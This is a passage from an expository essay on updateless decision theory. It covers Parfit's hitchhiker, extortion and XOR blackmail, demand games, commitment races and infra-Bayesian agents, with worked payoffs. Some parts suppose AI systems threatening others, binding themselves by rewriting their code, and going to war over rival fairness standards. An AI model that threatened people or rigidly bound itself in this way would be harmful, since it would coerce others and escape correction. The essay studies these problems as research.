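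Agents that decide after seeing the coin also say Up after heads, since Up yields at least 40 and Down yields at most 0. After tails they disagree. An evidential agent expects the Demon to have predicted its choice correctly, so it compares 34 for Up with 44 for Down. It says Down and averages 42 over the whole game.

Causal decision theorists have several rival theories for cases like this, and Weatherson concentrates on Dmitri Gallow's, which also counts the payoffs the agent would get if the prediction were wrong. Up would earn 40 if the Demon had expected Down, and Down would earn 22 if it had expected Up. Gallow's theory recommends Up because 34 + 40 is more than 22 + 44. An agent that follows it averages 127, the same as the updateless agent, even though after tails it doesn't consider what happens after heads.

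Weatherson considers only these four strategies. The following calculation is not in the paper but uses the same payoffs. Suppose the agent always says Up after tails, and after heads it says Down with a small probability ε. When the Demon hears Up, the probability of heads is (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), which is slightly below ½. A Demon that knows the agent's probabilities and wants to be right therefore guesses tails every time it hears Up. The policy's ex ante value is

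½ × (1 − ε) × 400 + ½ × 28 = 214 − 200ε.

With ε at 1%, that is 212. By making ε smaller, the agent can get as close to 214 as it likes, but it can't reach it, because at ε = 0 the Demon goes back to tossing a coin and the value drops to 127. If the agent instead deviates slightly in the other direction, always saying Up after heads but saying Down after tails with a tiny probability, Up becomes weak evidence of heads. The Demon then guesses heads whenever it hears Up, and the agent averages barely more than 40.

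The figure of 127 therefore depends on an exact tie and on how the Demon breaks it. Always saying Up would be worth 214 if the Demon broke ties in the agent's favour, and 40 if it broke them against the agent. The coin also has to be exactly fair. If heads has a probability of 51%, a Demon that expects Up both times guesses heads, so the follower of Gallow's theory gets 40. The evidential agent now does better, with just under 42. An agent that says Down about 4% of the time after heads, and always says Up after tails, gets nearly 210.

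As in the game with Top and Bottom, the gain from mixing disappears if the Demon foresees the agent's random draws. The mixture is then worth only 127 − 113ε, and always saying Up is the best policy. The card game is less sensitive to small changes in the agent's policy. The predictor can adjust p by small amounts, so such changes have only a small effect on the agent's loss.

### Who ends up richer, and why it may not matter

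Weatherson designed the game as a counterexample to an argument that David Lewis called "Why ain'cha rich?" Evidential theorists use the argument to conclude that one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is rational, because one-boxers foreseeably end up with more money than two-boxers. By the same reasoning, the coins-and-signals game would refute the evidential theory, because evidential theorists foreseeably do worse in it than followers of Gallow's theory. The reasoning wouldn't establish Gallow's theory either, since that theory recommends two-boxing and so does worse in Newcomb's problem. Weatherson concludes that doing better on average in some problem does not show that a decision theory is correct.

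To explain why, Weatherson replaces the payoff of 400 with a variable x. Always saying Up is then worth (108 + x)/4, so followers of Gallow's theory win more on average than evidential agents if x is above 60, and less if it is below 60. But x is a payoff for heads, and the two theories disagree only about what to say after tails, when x doesn't affect either theory's recommendation. Both theories are consequentialist in the sense that the value of a choice depends only on what can still follow from it. Average winnings also depend on branches that the choice can no longer affect. These averages are evidence about which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start, and a consequentialist can't consistently use that to decide what to do now.

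In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells (2019) had earlier objected that the richer agents may just have had better opportunities. Wells imagines an observer who puts a million dollars in the opaque box if the agent has blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to one-box and others tend to two-box, the one-boxers will be richer, but everyone should still take both boxes. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way, because one-boxers tend to face a full box and two-boxers an empty one.

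The comparison with eye colour is weaker for a predictor that takes the agent's policy as input, because the prediction would have been different if the policy had been different, while the agent's eye colour would not. Causal and evidential theorists were already arguing about something close to whether this dependence makes the full box something the agent achieved or something it was given.

Wells also offers a problem in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or, pointlessly, buy it for $3,000. A predictor has forecast which it will do and set a light accordingly:

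- on, if the box holds the cheque and the forecast is that the agent will take it for free
- off, if the box holds the invoice and the forecast is that the agent will buy it
- on or off at random in the other two cases

The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 not to see it.

Suppose the predictor is perfect and an evidential agent sees the light on. If it buys the box, the predictor must have forecast that, and then the light is on only if the box holds the cheque, so buying gains $3,000 for certain. Taking the box for free carries a one-in-three chance of the invoice and gains about $2,667 on average, so the agent buys. With the light off, buying loses about $3,667 on average and taking the box for free loses $4,000 for certain, so it buys again. Because it foresees this, it pays the $2,000 not to look, then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A causal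 agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. An updateless agent does the same, because no policy can affect what is in the box, so buying it or paying the fee would waste money.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed replied that the two agents in Wells's problem are not in equivalent situations, since they have different evidence about what they will do at the second stage. Weatherson answered that one-boxers and two-boxers also have different beliefs about what is in front of them, so Ahmed's reply would rule out the original argument too. This objection doesn't arise in the coins-and-signals game, because every agent says Up after heads and the Demon knows it, so all agents have the same beliefs when they see tails.

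Weatherson exempts theories that reject consequentialism in this sense, and UDT is one. Under UDT, an agent should choose a policy, and the payoff x still counts after the coin has landed tails. An updateless agent can therefore appeal to average winnings without contradicting itself. But this isn't independent evidence for UDT. If the agent's prior matches the real chances, average winnings are just ex ante value, which UDT maximises by definition. The appeal therefore won't persuade someone who doubts that ex ante value should decide what to do after an observation.

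### Should the plan still bind after the agent has looked?

William MacAskill raises this doubt in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), which criticizes a close relative of UDT. MacAskill proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent that knows for certain what state the world is in, and what each of its options will yield, should take the option that yields the most. An updateless agent violates this principle in the card game because it hides a low card even though it knows that showing the card costs nothing and hiding it costs 25 cents.

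MacAskill's own example has much higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take the right one. It left a note saying it had predicted that the agent would take the right box. Its error rate was one in a trillion trillion, and the agent will never meet another predictor. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box.

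An agent that always takes the right box pays $100, while one that always takes the left box has a 10⁻²⁴ chance of a horrible death. Always taking the left box has the higher ex ante value unless the agent values avoiding that death at more than 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill doesn't dispute the arithmetic but thinks it is irrelevant for an agent that can see the bomb.

Abram Demski replied in the comments that a problem with a stated error rate also describes the cases in which the predictor was right, and that we should judge a policy over all the cases. Demski holds that nobody should pose a decision problem without some account of how agents would get into it. Under such an account of the bomb problem, nearly every agent that takes the left box finds it empty. But a critic can accept this and still ask why an agent that knows it is the exception should act as if it didn't know.

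MacAskill also argued that judging by the prior leads to absurd choices in everyday life. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. The prior favours avocado, but they should obviously choose hummus. Demski answered that the policy with the highest ex ante value is to eat whichever sandwich one turns out to like.

In an ordinary problem like this one, the ex ante value is a sum with a separate part for each thing the agent might learn, so choosing the best policy amounts to updating on the evidence and then choosing the best act. The card game is different because the loss with a high card depends on p, which depends on what the agent would do with a low card, so the two parts of the sum can't be maximised separately. This reply answers the objection from the sandwich example, but not the objections from the low card and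 the bomb.

MacAskill would rather evaluate acts separately from people, so that it can be right to become someone who keeps secrets but still wrong to hide this particular low card. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026) takes a position in between, suggesting that agents should commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. They would then act just as updateless agents do, but could describe taking the left box as loyalty to their past selves and admit that the act itself is irrational. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) attributes the dispute to critics judging the branch while defenders judge the policy, and expresses doubt that the word "rational" can settle which of them is correct.

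In the later essay *Coherent Care*, Demski rejects the idea that the two sides are merely answering different questions. Demski argues that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and that good advice shouldn't set those decisions against one another. In the card game, an agent that shows a low card gains 25 cents at the expense of the agent it would have been with a high card.

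Demski acknowledges that an updateless agent needs a prior as well as its current beliefs, while causal and evidential agents can work from their current beliefs alone, and that it isn't clear what this prior should contain in real life. In a proposal that is not fully worked out, Demski also allows for an agent that cares only about what it gets in the actual world, however the coin landed. Such an agent makes no mistake by its own standards when it shows a low card, but if a predictor knows this about it, its expected loss before the deal is 50 cents instead of 25.

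## Threats, offers and demands, and what happens when both sides commit

The predictors in the card game and the coins-and-signals game always play, and the agent's policy only affects what they guess. Other predictors use their forecast to decide whether to deal with the agent at all. A bank turns away borrowers who would default, and an extortionist looks for victims who would pay. Once the bank has lent the money, the borrower would gain by keeping it, and once the extortionist has made a serious threat, the victim would gain by paying. An updateless agent instead repays the loan and refuses to pay the extortionist.

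### Parfit's hitchhiker

An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take it to the city if it promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand over the money. The driver can't enforce the promise but can tell with 99% accuracy whether it is sincere. The problem comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. The version in *Functional Decision Theory* counts being left to die as a loss of $1,000,000.

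Once it reaches the city, a causal agent keeps its money, because the driver has nothing more to give it. An evidential agent keeps its money too. It already knows that it has survived, so learning that it had paid would only be bad news. Both agents can foresee this in the desert, so neither can sincerely promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them there. The expected losses under the two policies are:

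- Pay in the city: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990
- Refuse in the city: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Paying is the better policy even if the driver is right only slightly more than half the time. Here the agent in the city is alive because its policy is to pay, whereas in counterfactual mugging the agent that pays never receives the reward.

*Functional Decision Theory* treats the problem as equivalent to Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent, on seeing both boxes full, to leave the $1,000 behind. Some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is because of the framing, since one story draws attention to death in the desert and the other to forgone money. It also seems morally wrong to cheat a rescuer, but perhaps not to cheat a predictor.

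The story doesn't say what the trip costs the driver, but suppose it costs $50 and the driver best-responds to the agent's policy. The driver will then stop for any agent whose policy is to pay more than $50, so the agent's best policy is to pay $51 and no more. In the original story, the agent has to pay $1,000 because the driver's price is fixed. A driver who would never accept less, whatever the agent's policy, has also made a commitment.

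### Threats made only to those who would pay

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* contains a problem in which the predictor is an extortionist. The agent is a wealthy AI system that trades on the stock market, and a researcher has obtained its source code and can predict it perfectly. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay.

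Once the researcher has released the virus, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so a causal agent pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent's policy is to refuse, the researcher would only lose money by releasing the virus, and so doesn't release it. The agent therefore loses $100 million with a policy of paying and nothing with a policy of refusing.

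The researcher, like a perfectly accurate driver, deals with the agent if and only if its policy is to pay. The agent should therefore compare being approached and paying with being left alone. The hitchhiker loses $1,000 if it is approached and pays, and $1,000,000 if it is left alone, so it should pay. The victim of the virus loses $100 million if it is approached and pays, and nothing if it is left alone, so it should refuse. Neither comparison includes being approached and refusing, because a perfect predictor never approaches an agent that would refuse. An agent that decides after the approach does consider that outcome, so it would cheat the driver and pay the researcher.

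In a variant called retro blackmail, the researcher has only the agent's original source code, and the agent has since had a chance to modify itself. A causal agent assumes that changing itself now won't affect what the researcher infers from the old code. If it is sure that the researcher expects it to pay, it concludes that modifying itself to refuse would only lose it money. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might give up $49 million to avoid the modification, since refusing would cost it $50 million more than paying. In the best-response model, the predictor knows the policy the agent actually follows, so this problem doesn't arise.

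### A blackmailer that threatens nothing

XOR blackmail looks like extortion but contains no threat. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent's house has termites, which would cost it $10,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the termites are there and forecasts what the agent would do on receiving a certain letter. The letter asks for $100 and explains that the predictor sends it only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the agent will pay. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or".) The expected losses are:

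- Pay on receiving the letter: 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 199
- Refuse on receiving the letter: 0.01 × 10,000 = 100

The agent's policy affects whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites. An agent that would pay gets the letter whenever its house has no termites, while one that would refuse gets it only when the house has them.

An evidential agent pays because, given that it has the letter, paying means there are no termites and it loses $100, while refusing means there are termites and it loses $10,000. Eells's argument from self-knowledge doesn't help here because, as *Functional Decision Theory* points out, the agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly. A causal agent refuses because paying wouldn't get rid of any termites.

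Soares and Fallenstein's original version had higher stakes. An investor faces a 0.4% risk of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the sender of the letter asks for $100 million. On average, the policy of paying loses $100.2 million and the policy of refusing loses $0.6 million.

The XOR blackmailer is a fixed-rule predictor. It writes to people with termites who won't pay, though it gains nothing by doing so. If it best-responded and postage cost anything, it would write only to people who would pay. The figures of 199 and 100 would stay the same, because people who refuse lose nothing by receiving a letter, so both kinds of predictor lead to the same recommendation here.

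None of the agents that decide after the approach matches the updateless agent in all three problems:

| Situation | Causal agent | Evidential agent | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker has reached the city | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Extortionist has released the virus | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| XOR letter has arrived | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |

### Threateners who don't respond to the policy

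An agent loses nothing by refusing to pay extortionists if all of them best-respond to its policy. Some may not, because they are spiteful, are wrong about the agent, or have committed to making the threat and carrying it out whatever the agent's policy is. Let t be the share of threateners who do not best-respond, D the harm they do if the agent refuses, and x the amount they demand. The rest threaten only agents whose policy is to pay.

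If the agent's policy is to pay, everyone threatens it and it loses x. If its policy is to refuse, only the stubborn ones threaten it, and its expected loss is tD. Refusing is therefore better when

t < x/D.

For a demand of $100 backed by a harm of $10,000, the agent should pay if more than 1% of threateners are stubborn. For the virus, where the demand is two thirds of the harm, the agent should refuse unless more than two thirds of such researchers would release it regardless.

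So small demands backed by great harm are the hardest to refuse. If t is 0.5% and the harm is still $10,000, refusing costs $50 on average, so the agent should refuse a demand for $100. But if the stubborn threateners ask for $49, the agent should pay. That makes extortion profitable for all the other extortionists, who will then ask for $49 as well.

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin find a threshold of the same form in the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or "dare" by driving straight on. A predictor that knows Alice's policy moves first, and Alice sees its move. If the predictor dares, Alice loses 1 by swerving and 10 by crashing. If it swerves, she can dare without losing anything. A best-responding predictor swerves if Alice's policy is to dare whatever it does, but a "crazy" predictor always dares. Alice should therefore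 always dare if the probability of a crazy predictor is below 1/10, which is x/D with x = 1 and D = 10.

### The demand game

The hitchhiker would like to pay $51 and the driver would like to get $1,000. Each does best if the other treats that preferred figure as fixed. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* credits Slepnev with a game that simplifies this conflict. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise neither gets anything.

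If an agent commits to writing n, a best-responding predictor writes 10 − n. An agent that commits to 9 gets $9, and the predictor accepts $1 because writing any higher number would earn it nothing. Committing to 10 is riskier because the predictor then gets nothing whatever it writes, so the agent gets $10 only if the predictor breaks the tie in the agent's favour.

In Soares and Fallenstein's account, a human plays against an updateless agent that can simulate the human completely. The human knows little about the agent except that it is a very good predictor, and so writes 9. The agent simulates the human, sees the 9 and writes 1. Its ability to predict has made it the follower, and Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that superior predictive power can harm an agent in this way.

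An updateless agent refuses to pay an extortionist, but whether it should likewise hold out for 5 depends on why the human wrote 9. If the human would have written 9 against any opponent, holding out earns nothing and the agent should take its $1. If the human wrote 9 only because they expected the agent to give in, a policy of holding out would have led them to write something else.

To follow that policy, the agent has to disregard what it learned from its simulation. UDT1.1 disregards observations when it chooses a policy, but it still uses whatever it can calculate, including the human's number. An agent that chooses its policy as if it had not yet made some of its own calculations is called *logically updateless*. The agent in Soares and Fallenstein's example isn't logically updateless, because it searches for mathematical proofs of what each policy would lead to. Once it can prove that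 the human writes 9, the best it can do is write 1.

The agent's winnings depend on what kind of player it is and what kind it meets:

| Agent | Opponent best-responds | Opponent has committed to 5 | Opponent has committed to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Commits to 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Best-responds | Undetermined | 5 | 1 |

Suppose two updateless agents, A and B, each assume the other is a best-responding predictor. A expects B to write 10 minus whatever A writes, so A writes 9, expecting B to write 1. B reasons the same way and also writes 9. Both predictions are wrong, and both agents get nothing.

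If B best-responds to A, B's number is a function of A's policy, so A's policy has to be settled independently of B's. If A best-responds to B, the reverse is required. If both players wait to respond, their numbers a and b have to satisfy b = 10 − a and a = 10 − b. These are the same equation, and it has eleven solutions, from 0 and 10 to 10 and 0. The model doesn't determine which one holds, so the table has an undetermined entry. Simulation doesn't help, because A would have to simulate B simulating A, and so on without end. The best-response model can describe a leader and a follower, but it can't be true of both sides if both are leaders.

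An agent that doesn't know whether its opponent has committed to 9 or will best-respond can assign a probability c to the commitment. Committing to 9 is then worth 9 × (1 − c), while writing 1 is worth 1 for certain, so committing is better unless c is above 8/9. If A and B both start with c = ½, each expects $4.50 from committing to 9, so both commit and get nothing. Both maximised ex ante value correctly, but their priors about each other were badly wrong.

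### Commitment races

If the side that commits first gets most of the money, both sides have a reason to commit quickly. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's past malice created their present options as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Whichever of two such agents commits first can therefore largely control the other.

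An agent commits first, regardless of clock time, if it commits before learning of the other's commitment. It can learn of that commitment by reasoning about the other agent as well as by observing it, so it may want to commit before it has thought very much. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents face pressure to do that early too. Both agents would benefit if each learned more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner. If they commit in ignorance of each other, they can end up like two players of Chicken who have both thrown out their steering wheels.

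Even commitments meant to be fair can conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying but define it differently. One thinks nobody should demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives them, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other applies the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, they go to war.

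A numerical example, which is not Kokotajlo's, shows how the standards can conflict. Suppose A can gain 5 while B gains 10. A can gain up to 10 in total, but each unit above 5 reduces B's gain by 2. The Nash solution gives A 5 and B 10, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 6.7. If A insists on 6.7 and B insists on 10, no agreement can satisfy both, and each sees the other as the bully.

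Kokotajlo considers the objection that intelligent agents would foresee commitment races and make better commitments, and replies that they face pressure to commit before they have thought enough to foresee the problem. Another objection is that serious threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system could bind itself much more firmly than a person can, by changing its code, and might be harder to retaliate against. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem. On first learning about updatelessness, Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless from then on, but was later glad that the resolution wasn't really binding.

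### Deciding what to learn from

Defenders of updatelessness reply that learning something never has to make an updateless agent worse off, because it can always do what it would have done without the information. Martín Soto, who has worked on logical updatelessness with Demski, accepts this but thinks the problem remains, because the agent must still use its prior to decide which of its actions should depend on which information.

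In Chicken, an agent that lets its move depend on its opponent's move will avoid a crash, but an opponent who knows this will dare. An agent whose policy is to dare regardless can make an opponent who responds to its policy swerve, but it will crash into one who doesn't respond to it. Which policy is better depends on how common the two kinds of opponent are. Soto concludes that no rule can specify, independently of an agent's beliefs, when the agent should let its actions depend on information. Agents that start with different priors may adopt different rules and fail to coordinate.

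Soto argues that having an agent learn everything first and decide afterwards what to use only moves the problem to the later decision. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, an opponent that foresees the dependence can exploit it. If the decision doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, the agent has in effect committed itself in advance.

Soto also doubts that more intelligence would automatically solve the problem. A Go player that improves will find it easier to beat a given human, but not to beat an equally improved copy of itself. Similarly, more intelligent agents may become better at reaching agreements, but also at getting a little more than their share.

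One proposed compromise is an agent that ignores its observations when choosing a policy but acts on anything it can calculate. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it still pays the driver in the hitchhiker problem. But it writes 1 when it calculates that its opponent will write 9, so opponents who understand it will write 9. Soto sees no guarantee that other agents won't exploit this.

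### Revising the prior

The threshold for refusing a threat assumes that the agent has thought of stubborn threateners. Macé and colleagues ask what an updateless agent should do if it hasn't. Their proposal, open-minded updatelessness, applies when an agent becomes aware of a possibility that its prior left out. The agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given what it can now conceive of. It then considers the policies consistent with what it has already done and follows the one that is best according to that prior.

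Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. Her policy is to dare, because she believes the predictor will always swerve in response. Then she sees it dare, and it occurs to her that it might be crazy. If she decides she should have given this a probability of ½, daring has an expected value of −5 and swerving is worth −1, so she swerves. A closed-minded Alice would stick to her original plan, and would crash if the predictor really was crazy.

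But a normal predictor can foresee Alice's change of mind. It dares in order to make her think of crazy predictors, and she swerves and loses 1. If she had been certain to keep her original plan, the normal predictor would have swerved and she would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues also define a version in which the agent returns to its old policy whenever the revision would make it exploitable in this way. Alice then dares, even though daring is the worse policy by her revised prior. They show that no approach can always be both optimal by the revised prior and immune to this kind of exploitation. They prefer optimality and accept that the agent will sometimes be exploited.

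Open-mindedness corrects a prior that omits something important, but it doesn't settle how much an opponent should be able to influence the agent by showing it new possibilities. Soto makes a similar criticism, that the proposal explores which partial commitments are likely to be worthwhile but leaves the underlying trade-off in place.

### Conditional commitments

An agent can give in to some opponents and refuse others. In a *program game*, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts, so how it treats an opponent can depend on how that opponent would treat it. In Chicken, for example, a program could offer to let a coin decide who swerves, but often drive straight against an opponent that always drives straight. Always driving straight would then be a bad choice for the opponent.

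The demand game shows how often such a program should give in. Suppose each program announces a demand, and the agent's program announces 5. If the other program demands 5 or less, the agent's program writes 5. If the other program demands a larger number n, the agent's program writes 10 − n with a probability just below 5/n, and otherwise writes 5, so that both get nothing. The other program then wins slightly less than 5 on average by demanding n, so it does best to demand 5.

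Against a demand of $9, the program could give in half the time, so the opponent would expect $4.50 and the agent 50 cents. If the agent always gave in, it would get a dollar from an opponent that never budges, but opponents that respond to its policy would then demand $9 as well. Against a demand of $6, it could give in 80% of the time, leaving the opponent an expected $4.80 and itself $3.20. If one player rigidly demanded $5 and the other $6, both would get nothing, so the program makes a small disagreement about fairness much less costly.

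These programs don't remove the incentive to commit to 9. A program that always writes 9 still gets $9 from any opponent that simply best-responds. A program that demands 5 does better only if enough opponents punish large demands. The method also requires that each side can read the other's program before fixing its own demand, but in a commitment race both sides may have fixed their demands already.

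*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally argued that an agent can easily resist this sort of influence by not simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author still thought the post's solution might prevent disaster if both sides race to commit and their commitments overlap slightly, much as giving in 80% of the time does in the demand game.

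Another proposal is to impose a waiting period before any commitment becomes binding. Each side could then see what the other had chosen and confirm or withdraw its own commitment. But the decision to confirm could depend on what others had decided, and that might start a new race that the protocol would also have to control.

Researchers were still studying *safe Pareto improvements* in 2026. These are changes in how agents bargain that would leave every side better off than under its original way of bargaining, without settling who should get the larger share. Two sides might agree, for instance, to settle incompatible demands by a harmless contest instead of a war, and each could keep its own view of what is fair. But an agent that has already committed itself too rigidly may be unable to accept such an agreement, so even this approach depends on what the agents commit to early on.

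## Responses to histories that never happen

The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker leaves some agents in the desert after predicting that they would keep their money once they reached the city. Those agents never get to make that choice, but what they plan to do still determines whether they live.

A best-responding predictor has to consider such histories, because it compares all its possible responses, including the ones it rejects. Suppose again that the trip costs the driver $50, and that the agent's policy is to pay x dollars on arrival. Making the trip is worth x − 50 to the driver, and driving on alone is worth 0. To compare the two, the driver needs to know x, which is the agent's action in the history where the agent reaches the city. If x is 0, the driver drives on alone, and that history has probability zero because of what the agent would have done in it.

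A history can also have probability zero because of the agent's own earlier actions. If a firm's policy is never to apply for a loan, Bayes' rule doesn't tell the bank what to believe on receiving an application, since sound and weak firms both have zero probability of sending one. When the predictor knows the policy, this gap doesn't affect the firm's ex ante value, because the bank's response to an application is weighted by the probability of an application, which is zero. For the same reason, the Demon's reaction to an unexpected word in the coins-and-signals game doesn't change the ex ante value of any policy.

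The driver's question about the city is hard to state. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* explains that if the driver never errs, an agent that never pays can't be in the city. Supposing that it is there contradicts the description of the problem, and anything follows from a contradiction. The situation becomes possible if we suppose that the driver errs one time in 10,000, but an agent may want to treat a perfect driver differently from a nearly perfect one.

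The post solves this by considering inputs instead of situations. "First the desert, then the city" is a sequence of observations, and the driver predicts what the decision algorithm would return for that sequence. This output can be worked out even if the algorithm could never receive the sequence in reality. UDT already does something very similar, because a policy has an entry for every history, including those the agent could not observe without contradiction.

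### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. The first box holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. A best-responding predictor would follow this rule if, for example, its payoff were 1 for filling the box when the agent then takes only that box, -1 for filling it when the agent then takes both, and 0 for leaving it empty.

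The agent has four deterministic policies:

| If the second box is empty | If the second box is full | What the agent sees | What it gets | History with probability zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | Full box | $1,000,000 | Empty box |
| Take both | Take one | Full box | $1,000,000 | Empty box |
| Take one | Take both | Empty box | $0 | Full box |
| Take both | Take both | Empty box | $1,000 | Full box |

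The first two policies are optimal. They differ only in what the agent would do if it saw an empty box, which never happens under either policy, so UDT1.1 has to break a tie. Taking both boxes in that case is safer if there is any chance that the predictor will leave the box empty by mistake.

An agent that decides after looking takes both boxes whatever it sees, since that always gets it an extra $1,000. The predictor foresees this and leaves the second box empty, so the agent gets only $1,000. Its plan to take both boxes when the second is full costs it $999,000, even though it never sees the second box full.

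### Planning for the worst forecast

These calculations assume that the agent already knows how the predictor reacts to each policy. An agent that has to learn about its surroundings faces a problem that Vanessa Kosoy, who developed the theory of *infra-Bayesianism* with Alex Appel, explained in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. An agent can only work with hypotheses simpler than itself, so none of its hypotheses can completely describe a predictor that can simulate it. Ordinary Bayesian learning offers few guarantees when the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses.

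In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe only part of the environment. For example, a hypothesis about a sequence of bits might be that every even-numbered bit is 0, with the odd-numbered bits left unspecified. The hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that satisfy this description. The agent judges a policy by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set. If the agent has several hypotheses, it averages the worst-case values, weighting each by the prior probability of its hypothesis.

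To represent a predictor, the hypothesis leaves the forecast open. An episode of the problem then works like this:

1. The state of the world includes a predicted policy, which the agent can't see. It may be any policy.
2. As long as the agent acts as the predicted policy prescribes, the next observation has the probability that it would have in the original problem under the predicted policy.
3. If the agent acts differently, the result is a logical contradiction. That course of events stops, and its probability disappears from the calculation.
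4. When the episode ends, the next one starts with a new predicted policy, which may again be any policy.

We can imagine an opponent, whom Kosoy and Appel call Murphy, who chooses the predicted policy to hurt the agent as much as possible. If we score outcomes as losses from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), probability that has disappeared adds nothing to the expected loss, so Murphy has a reason to avoid contradictions.

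In the original Newcomb's problem, Murphy can do no better than predict correctly. If the agent one-boxes after a forecast of two-boxing, it contradicts the forecast at once, which leaves no loss to count. The agent therefore compares $1,000,000 for one-boxing with $1,000 for two-boxing, and one-boxes. In counterfactual mugging, the agent can contradict a false forecast only if the coin lands tails, but losing that half of the probability is enough to deter Murphy, so the agent pays.

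In the first version of the theory, an agent that proved a forecast wrong went to "Nirvana", a state of infinite reward. Kosoy argues that a perfect predictor never makes a wrong forecast, so the agent will never observe anything that conflicts with its belief in Nirvana. This is a reply to the objection that Nirvana changes the problem, since an agent that one-boxes after a forecast of two-boxing should find an empty box and get nothing. Kosoy and Appel later found that they could replace Nirvana with a contradiction. The set of possible continuations is then empty, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by the usual convention, which explains the infinite reward.

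### A forecast that nobody can prove wrong

This method fails in the transparent problem. The next table shows what the agent gets for each combination of real and predicted policies. Each policy lists the action for an empty box first and the action for a full box second.

| Real policy | Predicted: one if full | Predicted: one, both | Predicted: both, both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, one | $1,000,000 | $0 | Contradiction | $0 |
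| Both, one | $1,000,000 | Contradiction | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One, both | Contradiction | $0 | Contradiction | $0 |
| Both, both | Contradiction | Contradiction | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that judges policies by their worst case expects to find the second box empty whichever policy it follows. It therefore ranks "both, one" no higher than "both, both", although "both, one" actually earns $1,000,000 and "both, both" earns $1,000. It ranks "one, one" tied for last, although that policy also actually earns $1,000,000.

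Suppose the agent would leave the $1,000 behind if it saw a full box. Murphy predicts that it would take both, so the box is empty. The agent therefore never sees a full box and can't show that the prediction was wrong.

*Pseudocausality* excludes such cases. Call an outcome compatible with a policy if the policy prescribes every action in it. A problem satisfies pseudocausality if it has an optimal policy π* such that any policy π whose possible outcomes are all compatible with π* is also optimal. In other words, if π differs from π* only at histories that have probability zero under π, then π is also optimal.

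The transparent problem has two candidates for π*, and both fail:

- If π* is "one, one", consider "one, both". Its only outcome is that the agent sees an empty box, takes it and gets nothing. This is compatible with π*, but "one, both" is not optimal.
- If π* is "both, one", consider "both, both". Its only outcome is that the agent sees an empty box, takes both and gets $1,000. This is also compatible with π*, and "both, both" is not optimal either.

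It matters which policy gives the history probability zero. In a variant of the problem, the predictor leaves the second box empty if and only if the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is now to take only the second box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full, which earns $1,001,000. Under this policy, as in the first version, the agent never sees an empty box. But if Murphy predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the second one empty, the agent does see it empty and takes only that box, which contradicts the prediction. Murphy therefore has to predict correctly, and the agent finds the best policy.

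According to *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a post in Kosoy and Appel's original series, a perfect predictor causes no trouble if the agent has to make a bad situation worse to prevent it from arising, but it does if the agent has to make a good situation worse to make it possible. Refusing to pay an extortionist is an example of the first case. If Murphy predicts that the agent would pay, the threat arrives and the agent refuses, which proves Murphy wrong. The hitchhiker's problem is an example of the second. If Murphy predicts that the agent would keep the money, the driver leaves and the agent has no way to prove otherwise. An infra-Bayesian agent of this kind can therefore learn to resist a perfect extortionist, but it can't learn that paying a perfect driver is worthwhile.

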